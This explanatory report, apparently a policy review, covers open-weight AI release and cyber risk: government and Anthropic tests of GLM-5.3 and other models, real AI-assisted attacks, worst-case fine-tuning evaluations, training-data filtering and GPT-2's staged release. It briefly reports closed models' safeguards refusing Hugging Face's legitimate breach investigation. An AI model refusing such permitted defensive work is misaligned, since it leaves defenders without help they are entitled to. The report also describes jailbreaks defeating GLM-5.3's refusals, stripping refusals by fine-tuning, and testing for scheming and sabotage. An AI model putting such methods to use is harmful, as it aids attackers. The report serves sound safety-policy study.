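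The open models were also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one full run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far on average, but $1,000 would pay for 840 runs with it, compared with 11 with Opus. An attacker who can afford hundreds of attempts may care more about the best run than the average one.

AISI probably slightly underestimated the open models in these tests, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But its ranges had no defenders responding to the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeded there might not succeed against a well-protected company.

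AISI describes the lag as preparation time. During it, defenders who can use the best closed models can find and fix flaws before anyone can download models with similar abilities but without the same safeguards. The institute would not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps it saw in April in two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August.

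### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. It gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. On 29 September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a freely downloadable model, now had strong abilities of the same kind. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

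*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports two tests of how well models can attack software. In one, the models had to produce a complete, working attack using a known bug in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web page code. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily produce if the attempts were independent. In the other, they had to take full control of programs from various open-source projects. GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

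Anthropic regards the move from zero to 4% as crossing a threshold. The success rates are low, but an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. In a less formal trial, a researcher had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a copy of a popular browser and spent less than an hour of their own time on it. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

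Other testers reached broadly similar results. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model on 17 September. AsiaOne reported in October that Irregular had found the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. If Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview is right, the lag was about four months, at the short end of AISI's range.

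Fasano and colleagues also found that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never got past those of the protected Claude models. This shows that Z.ai made casual misuse easy, since users didn't have to alter the model. The result is less informative about skilled attackers. Stronger refusals would have slowed them only briefly, because they could have removed the refusals from the downloaded weights, so the decision to publish mattered more for them than the quality of the safeguards.

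*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights for a time because of the cyber risk. Z.ai acknowledged that once it published them, it could not control how people modified or used the model.

### What attackers have actually done

Anthropic ran its tests in isolated environments, on targets built for the tests. The tests measured what GLM-5.3 can do, so they don't show whether anyone has used it to cause harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, criticised the warning on these grounds on 6 October. He pointed out that more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). He thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

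Lambert's point is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it doesn't prove that the model is harmless. A month is short, and victims often don't know what software an intruder used. Z.ai doesn't see what people do with their copies, so its records can't confirm or rule out serious hidden misuse. Evidence has to come mainly from victims and investigators.

The best available account comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on attacks and helps them respond. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that software companies were finding and fixing flaws at a record pace. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation,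 but the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months.

On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks". These are programs, originally designed for authorised security testing, that direct an AI model through an attack. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

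The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of such programs, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". This is direct evidence that open-weight models contribute to real attacks. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues could not find such evidence for automated vulnerability detection. But the NCSC's statement also covers closed models that criminals reach through resellers, and it gives no figures for either kind, so we can't tell from it how many attacks would have happened if every developer had kept its weights private.

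The attacks also differ from those in Anthropic's tests. GLM-5.3 alarmed Anthropic because it could build sophisticated new exploits. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the tools gave attackers no abilities that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. They made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. An unprotected API or a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. The agency thought ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also thought the attacks were fairly easy to detect because they were so noisy, though later tools may be stealthier.

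Measured capability and observed harm have both grown, but the harm doesn't yet confirm the warning about GLM-5.3, because weaker models, including some from before August, could probably have carried out many of the attacks the NCSC describes. In the marginal-risk framework, open models seem to have increased the number of ordinary attacks, though nobody has measured by how much. Any harm they add through new exploits is still a forecast, though good laboratory evidence supports it.

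### Does wide access favour defenders or attackers?

In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta backed an open letter supporting open-weight models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply. The blogger Zvi discussed the letter in *AI #179 Part 2* under the dismissive heading "People Just Say Yay Open Weights". The dispute continued after GLM-5.3 came out. In October, Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasted two chief executives on opposing sides, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models, and Amodei, who favours more caution.

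Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a few companies from gaining too much power over the technology. That argument doesn't depend on security, but supporters of open weights also argue that openness makes people safer. Their best example is a breach at the model host Hugging Face.

The breach involved closed models from OpenAI. When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. Investigating a break-in means examining attack code, so a filter can misclassify it as planning one. *when guardrails go wrong* treats the episode as clear evidence that open models make cyber defence easier. Z.ai made a similar case for GLM-5.3, writing that an open world "must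 also have an open shield", and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

Advocates of restriction can reply that defenders don't need public weights for this. OpenAI and Anthropic let organisations register to use their most capable models for security work, and Glasswing's partners found thousands of flaws through a closed programme. The Hugging Face case still shows a weakness in this answer. A small organisation in the middle of a breach may not have registered or may not meet the developer's conditions, but it could use open weights without asking the developer for access.

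The argument that public weights help attackers is mainly about time. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too, but restricting Mythos Preview was meant to give defenders a head start, and GLM-5.3 ended it after about four months. Once a flaw is found, someone has to write and test a fix, and then every organisation that runs the software has to install it, a step attackers don't have. The programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, thinks AI can now find and fix flaws faster than people can, and that deploying the fixes is the hard part that remains.

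In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer there, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because autonomous defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on. He quotes a security maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker can let an AI agent try things and accept that many will fail, but a hospital can't let one change its network settings by trial and error, because a mistake could shut down the systems it was meant to protect.

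Joshua Saxe was Meta's technical lead for AI security and co-founded a security company after leaving. In the ChinaTalk interview *cyber apocalypse now*, Saxe argued that AI had so far favoured defenders, partly by helping them remove bugs on a large scale, but expected governments to turn open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi into powerful cyber weapons through further training. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe adds a risk of fraud, in which altered open models keep up long, convincing relationships with victims under little human supervision. Saxe nevertheless wants the debate to move beyond denying attackers access.

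The NCSC's evidence suggests that whether wide access favours attackers or defenders depends on the defender. Large software companies and well-run open-source projects are already using AI to fix flaws at a record rate, and cheap open models should let smaller projects do the same. Organisations that don't fix known flaws benefit little, and they are the ones the NCSC sees under attack. For them, wide access has probably favoured the attackers so far. Another four months of delay would have helped them only if they had used the time to fix those flaws.

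### Who gains commercially?

Each side accuses the other of arguing from self-interest, with some reason. Nvidia sells processors and gains customers when more organisations run their own models. Microsoft rents out computers that people run models on. Meta resumed publishing weights in August, the month after the letter.

Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses business when customers choose open ones. By AISI's figures, on tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. *when guardrails go wrong* accuses the closed developers of increasing their lobbying because open models have almost caught up. It also repeats the investor Bill Gurley's remark that open-sourcing is a well-established business strategy, which implies that companies that publish weights have commercial motives too.

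These interests are a reason to check the claims, and outsiders have checked some of them. AISI and CAISI have no model to sell, and their findings support Anthropic's view that open models are close behind in cyber skills. jyn acknowledges that Anthropic has a financial reason to discourage the use of open models, but thinks the company is right about GLM-5.3. On the other side, closed models' safeguards caused real difficulty for Hugging Face as a defender, regardless of who profits from the example.

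### Would mandatory testing amount to a ban?

Some supporters of open weights argue that mandatory testing before release would amount to a ban. Whether it would depends on what developers would have to prove. Suppose a law required evidence that a model's safeguards would keep working after release. AISI says that no current approach guarantees the safety of open-weight models, so no developer of a dangerously capable one could honestly meet that standard, and the law would in effect ban its release.

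A law could instead require developers to use worst-case fine-tuning to test how much harm a model could do without its safeguards. A model with weak cyber abilities would pass, even if anyone could remove its refusals. The law would allow most research models and stop only those above a chosen level of danger, so "ban" would be a poor description of it. Small developers might still object to the cost of the tests, which would be harder for a university to bear than for Meta.

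But the charge becomes more plausible over time. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, a fixed limit that today's best closed models exceed would cover the best open models within a year, and more ordinary ones later. To keep the ban from growing, regulators would have to raise the limit as defences improved, deciding each time how much marginal risk to accept.

A national rule also has limited reach. GLM-5.3 comes from a Chinese company, Z.ai, and people around the world already have copies. If the United States alone stopped its developers from publishing capable models, attackers could keep using Chinese ones, and American researchers and defenders who needed weights would also depend on Chinese models. This is a strong argument against acting alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that includes China. It doesn't apply to a future model that would be the first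 of its kind to have its weights published.

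## How can a model be tested before its weights are published?

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can test it much as customers will use it, with the refusals, filters and monitoring in place. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it, so its developer also has to estimate what a capable person who wants to do harm could make it do.

Developers of open-weight models have often reported only how many unsafe requests the model refuses. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that this measures the version the developer releases, while a determined attacker will use an altered one. Altering a model can take very little work. Tse and colleagues cite research on "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated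 some of the best methods. Most attackers wouldn't have to do this themselves, since one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for everyone else.

### The developer plays the attacker

In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the testers first choose an attacker to imitate and decide how much skill, money and time that person has. They then train a private copy of the model to stop refusing requests. A more thorough test also trains the copy in the dangerous subject and gives it tools such as a web browser. Finally, the testers compare the altered copy with a danger level set in advance and with models that people can already get.

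A model may score poorly on questions about weapons because it lacks the ability to answer them or because that ability has been suppressed. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, the American developer Thinking Machines Lab recommends extra training, called adversarial fine-tuning, to distinguish missing abilities from suppressed ones that an attacker could easily restore.

The result of a test depends heavily on what kind of attacker the developers assume. A hobbyist with one graphics card may be unable to make a model dangerous when a well-funded team could. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, developers often leave this assumption vague. The paper proposes that, before testing, they specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers similarly register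 how they will analyse a trial before they run it, so that they can't change the analysis to suit the results.

Even a well-designed test gives firmer evidence of danger than of safety. If the altered copy can do something harmful, the test shows that the model can be made dangerous, but if it can't, the testers may have used the wrong method. The same paper quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can reveal a dangerous system but "cannot show that it is safe". Showing safety is harder when the weights are public, because attackers can retrain the model years later with better methods than the testers had.

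### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in hacking or in biology and chemistry, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Under OpenAI's own safety policy, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get without it, to create a known biological threat.

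Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialised data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods, which are probably better than those most attackers have. The training reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one copy in biology, with web browsing, and another on hacking challenges.

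OpenAI compared these copies with o3, one of its leading closed models, which it had already judged to be below High. For biology, it used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the closed model. It also compared the biology copy with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The outside tester, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests with OpenAI.

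| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests chosen by OpenAI | One point better on one, worse on three | About level or slightly better on three, clearly better on one |
| Four SecureBio tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
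| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

The biology copy improved mainly because it no longer refused and had learned to use the browser well. Neither change helped the hacking copy, because the original model had never refused the hacking tests and the copy rarely found anything useful online. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate on the professional challenges. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

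OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability, even after this training. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss. OpenAI published the weights, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that doing so might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public.

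The comparison with other open models probably overstates the risk that gpt-oss adds, because Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other models and so underestimated what attackers could already get from them. The finding that gpt-oss stayed below High may understate the risk, because their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try putting back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for the tasks that worried them.

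### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, on 15 July 2026. It wasn't one of the most capable models of the time, so the company mainly asked whether publishing it would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) describes three kinds of evidence.

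The company's own tests of Inkling covered dangerous subjects such as weapons and hacking, as well as ordinary misuse. One set paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations also had early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how Inkling responded to vulnerable people, for example in conversations about suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could detect that it was being tested.

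The third part was a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case abilities. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says the weapons and hacking tests also included versions of the model with refusals suppressed. The company concluded that Inkling posed no risk of giving attackers materially more help than other open-weight models already did, and it published the weights.

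The model card also reports refusal scores. On FORTRESS, a set of prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, Inkling scored 78.0% for safety and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0%. This difference matters to a business that wants a well-behaved chatbot, but very little to an attacker who removes the refusals from both models, which is why the fine-tuning study was necessary. The company also advises putting separate filters around Inkling, because it sometimes went along with harmful requests framed as role-play. These filters can help a business too, but an attacker can run the model without them.

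In OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues used only test scores to measure what the model added, but acknowledged that ease of use might matter too. Thinking Machines also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, could make an existing harmful ability easier to use. It brought in outsiders to examine a wider range of dangers as well. In both cases, though, the company that wanted to release the model made the final decision.

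### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Fine-tuning can quickly make a model reveal knowledge it was trained to withhold, but it should take longer to teach the model something it never learned. A developer can therefore search the training text for dangerous material, such as documents useful for making biological weapons, and remove it before training.

In a controlled study, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They then tried to train the missing knowledge back in, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of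 ability in unrelated subjects.

Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences currently available for open-weight models, but they don't think developers should rely on it alone. A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, so connecting it to a search engine may undo much of the benefit. Researchers also don't yet know which texts produce which abilities. Thinking Machines adds that a model with good general reasoning might infer what the developer removed.

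Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this cut, and found that the two did about equally well in biology. Half of a large collection may be enough to learn from. They also found the result somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that attackers might not gain much by putting the missing text back.

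Filtering should work best where an ability depends on specialised facts that appear in few documents. Hacking is harder to filter out because much of it is ordinary programming skill put to a different use.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 and published as open weights in November. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. Moonshot also trained a version with that material left in, and used its own test to measure how well both versions could exploit real software flaws.

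The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement. They mattered more for Moonshot's rank among open models, because they put the released model below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

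The effect was probably small because Moonshot AI was adding to a model that already existed, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered the text before their models had learned anything. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training. That training also made the model much better at programming in general, and some of that skill carries over to hacking.

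The 81% score also describes only the model as released. A worst-case test would try to train the lost ability back in, and the uncut version's score gives a rough idea of how far an attacker with enough computing power might get. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing both figures. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of the cuts frank and unusual for a model launch.

An outside test soon cast doubt on whether the cuts had achieved their purpose. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from new simulated networks with stronger defences than those AISI had used before. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three of these networks. Neither model completed the hardest one. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level, so even with the cuts it extended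 what freely available models could do.

### How four judgements become a release decision

Tests can show what a model can do, but someone still has to decide how much capability is too much. The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 for Concordia AI and Z.ai bases this decision on four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the developer has to judge | What changes when the weights are public |
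|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people will use the model, and under what rules and oversight | They can use it anywhere, including on private machines that nobody monitors |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm, from criminals to careless users to faults in the model | Everyone gets the model at once, from casual users to teams as well equipped as the developer |
| Enabling capability | What harmful acts the model makes possible without its safeguards | The developer has to count what a well-resourced team could add by fine-tuning |
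| Societal resilience | How well society can prevent the harm or recover from it | Defenders can adapt the model too, but they have to move faster than attackers |

The first three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of it society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when:

danger from environment, threat source and capability > what society can absorb

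Publishing the weights makes the first two dimensions worse, so an open-weight model crosses the threshold at a lower capability than a closed one. Whether a model crosses the threshold can also change over time, even if the model stays the same, because defences may improve or weaken.

The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if people modify the model to cause harm, and the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, so the developer limits access, for instance by admitting only approved researchers or offering the model through an API, while it considers whether to publish. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, society's defences are the only remaining protection.

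Suppose a worst-case test shows that a model can break into a common type of office server through a known flaw. Anyone could run the model unmonitored, and ordinary criminals could afford to. If half of all organisations haven't yet fixed the flaw, the model belongs in the yellow zone, and the developer might share it first with people who can help the others fix it. Once nearly everyone has installed the fix, the model could move to green. If it could instead shut down hospitals in a way nobody knew how to prevent, it would belong in red.

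The framework gives no formula for combining the four dimensions and asks for a "holistic judgment". This lets a developer consider circumstances that a fixed score would miss, but two careful assessors could put the same model in different zones. Tse and colleagues present the release of Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of careful practice, since Z.ai let approved security partners examine the model first and published the weights only after safety evaluations. But someone who put more emphasis on Anthropic's later tests of the model, and on how slowly many organisations fix known flaws, could reasonably have kept it in the yellow zone for longer.

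### Ten small increases

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied partly on the common rule that a release is acceptable if it adds little to what existing open models can do. Moonshot had a similar aim when it cut K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. The rule follows from the idea of marginal risk, but the small increases it permits can add up to a larger danger over a series of releases.

Suppose developers may publish any model that raises the risk by no more than 10% above that of the most dangerous open model already available. If the risk starts at 100 and each new model uses the full allowance, then:

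risk after n releases = 100 × 1.1ⁿ

The first release raises the risk to 110, the fifth to 161 and the tenth to 259. Although every developer has followed the rule, the risk is now more than two and a half times its starting level. Developers could avoid this by also measuring each model against the original 100. With a limit of 150, the fourth release would pass at 146 and the fifth would fail at 161.

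In hacking, the baseline for judging how much risk a new open model adds has already risen. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss in August 2025, even the closed o3 could not complete any of the simulated attacks without hints. Eleven months later, Thinking Machines compared Inkling with open models including GLM-5.2, which AISI and CAISI rated level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at hacking. Both companies concluded that they were adding little, and both may have been right, but the baseline was much higher the second time. Wallace and colleagues foresaw this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, in case a series of releases gradually reached a dangerous level without any one standing out. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated increases call for a different threshold.

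Supporters of the rule can reply that withholding one model achieves little when equally capable ones are already public. The numbers above support this. A developer that holds back the tenth model keeps the risk at 236 instead of 259, and only until someone else publishes a similar one. If the tenth model is no more dangerous than the ninth, holding it back prevents almost no harm, and outside researchers lose the chance to study it.

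This is a good defence of releasing a model that truly equals the rest, though similar test scores don't prove equality, since one model may be cheaper to run or easier to alter. It is a weaker defence of releasing a model that is slightly more dangerous. Each of the ten developers could truthfully say that its own restraint would make little difference, but if all ten released their models for that reason, the risk would still reach 259. A limit on the total would prevent this only if every developer able to exceed it kept to it.

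## Does releasing a model in stages reduce the risk?

A developer that is unsure about a model can release it in stages, watch how people use it at each stage, and stop if the results are bad. Staged release adds evidence from real use to the developer's earlier tests, and it delays publishing the full weights, which cannot be undone. OpenAI made the best-known attempt in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model tiny by current standards.

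### GPT-2, from February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model could continue an opening passage coherently for a page or more, but it took a few tries to get a good sample, and the model sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts.

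OpenAI therefore published only a smaller version, with about 8% as many weights as the full model, which it withheld along with the training code and data. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It also acknowledged that other researchers could rebuild the model and publish it. OpenAI expected its approach to limit how many organisations would do this at first, and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

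In its February post, OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May, it announced that it would publish the remaining versions from smallest to largest, and share the largest ones with selected partners beforehand.

| Date in 2019 | Weights in the published version | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The full model writes coherent text, and people could misuse it |
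| May | 355 million | Many other groups could already train a model like this one |
| August | 774 million | Readers find the text almost as credible as real news, and software can't detect it reliably enough |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | The full model is only slightly more convincing than the August version, and there is no strong evidence of misuse |

The early posts listed the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. Synced (2019) reported the final stage on the day it happened, nearly nine months after the announcement.

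In May, OpenAI judged that the 355-million-parameter version carried more risk of misuse than the first release but much less than the full model. It also considered how soon others might publish a similar model and how much people wanted this one for useful purposes. This was an early form of the marginal-risk reasoning that Kapoor and colleagues later turned into a framework. To help outsiders study how to detect machine-generated text, OpenAI released large sets of text generated by all four sizes of the model, including the two it was still withholding.

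By August OpenAI had four academic research partners. Cornell University studied whether readers would believe machine-written news. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how terrorists and extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect its writing after fine-tuning. OpenAI also published a non-commercial legal agreement that other organisations could use to share models in the same way.

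### How convincing was the text?

Cornell researchers Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to judge news articles. In one group, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, as OpenAI reported in August. The 72% reflects what the model and a person could do together, because a person periodically picked which of the model's samples to show, to imitate a real disinformation campaign.

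The Cornell team also scored the model sizes for credibility on a ten-point scale. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The full model was twice the size of the 774-million version but scored only 0.19 points higher, and OpenAI said in November that this small difference made it more inclined to publish.

This was fairly weak support for the decision. According to the methods appendix to *All the News that’s Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the published version of the Cornell research, the team surveyed people about the three models on three different dates, starting with 125 people for each version of a story about North Korea. A difference as small as 0.19 could partly reflect who happened to answer. A score for a finished article also doesn't measure how many tries it took to produce, and in May OpenAI had described ease of producing coherent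 text as the full model's main advantage.

The Middlebury researchers showed that misuse was possible. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing and got versions that could produce propaganda for each ideology.

OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. That sounds high, but OpenAI thought a system in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. An example shows why. Suppose a website checks a million posts, of which 10,000 come from a machine, and its detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds:

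machine-written posts caught = 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500

human posts wrongly flagged = 0.05 × 990,000 = 49,500

Humans would have written about five of every six flagged posts. If accuracy rose to 99.9%, the website would catch 9,990 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 990 human ones. OpenAI also found that text from larger or fine-tuned models was harder to detect. It concluded that detection software needed to be combined with human judgement and information about who had posted the text.

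### The search for misuse

By November OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it had found no code written for the purpose and no actual case of misuse. It acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

The absence of misuse doesn't show that staging worked, because the model may never have been dangerous enough to attract harmful uses. That seems more likely than staging having prevented them, since the 774-million-parameter version was almost as convincing as the full model and had been public for more than two months without any known abuse. If so, OpenAI could have published everything in February and probably little would have gone wrong. But nobody knew that then, and OpenAI could find out only by letting people use the model.

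### The students who rebuilt GPT-2

Other people were already rebuilding the model. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes one such attempt, which in June involved working through the errors and gaps in the documentation for Google's specialised processors. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. Some had adopted staging themselves. Hugging Face held back its large version, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large version of Grover, a similar model they had built. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a version of its model comparable to the public GPT-2.

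This voluntary restraint ended in August, when Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2, described in *OpenGPT-2*. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted Grover's code and gathered web pages much as OpenAI had, by following links that Reddit users had approved. Training took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. Their model performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the text they tested.

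Gokaslan and colleagues argued that delaying GPT-2's release could protect people only if the model was hard to copy, and that two students had just shown it wasn't. They added that such models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so defenders needed them. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* presented the students' copy as a challenge to OpenAI's approach.

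The challenge was only partly fair, because OpenAI had said from the start that others could reproduce its work. It had claimed only to be gaining time, and it gained about six months. But if two beginners could reproduce the model, a state-run propaganda agency could easily have done so too, and it would have had no reason to announce it.

### Publicity, secrecy and OpenAI's answer

Many AI researchers resented the decision to withhold GPT-2. *How to Share Dangerous AI* attributes their resentment to the lack of code and training details, which others needed to check OpenAI's results. Some critics also accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention.

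Others thought OpenAI was right. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, argues that fake news can work without being coherent or convincing, so the model's mistakes were not reassuring. It also raises concerns about astroturfing, in which someone fakes public support by posting under many names.

OpenAI answered the complaint about openness by saying that biotechnology and computer security had long debated when to hold back dangerous findings, and that AI would need to do the same. In November it added that models larger than GPT-2 had come out since August, but it had kept to its timetable to give the field a complete test case.

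The record can't show whether OpenAI was seeking publicity, because that is a question of motive. OpenAI eventually published every version, along with findings that made its original warning look less urgent, which a company interested only in attention would have had little reason to do. The harm to science is easier to establish. For nearly nine months, only OpenAI and its chosen partners could study the real full-sized model, and the students who tried several times to ask OpenAI about its methods got no answer.

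### Staging by size, depth of access or audience

A developer can widen access to a model in different ways, and each produces different evidence.

A developer can stage a release by size, publishing a small version first and larger ones later. This has the considerable advantage of giving outside researchers real weights at every stage, but a small model may not reveal what a larger one can do. The credibility of GPT-2's output rose fairly smoothly with size, whereas AISI saw sudden jumps in the hacking ability of leading models in April 2026. The developer also cannot take back the weights released at any stage.

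A developer that stages a release by depth of access gives everyone the same model, first through an API, then perhaps with fine-tuning, and finally as published weights. Before publishing the weights, the developer can see what people ask for and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Stability AI planned this for its image generator, but a leak cut the plan short, and Solaiman concludes that developers have to guard the weights between stages. Developers also can't fully predict from API use what people will do with the weights in private.

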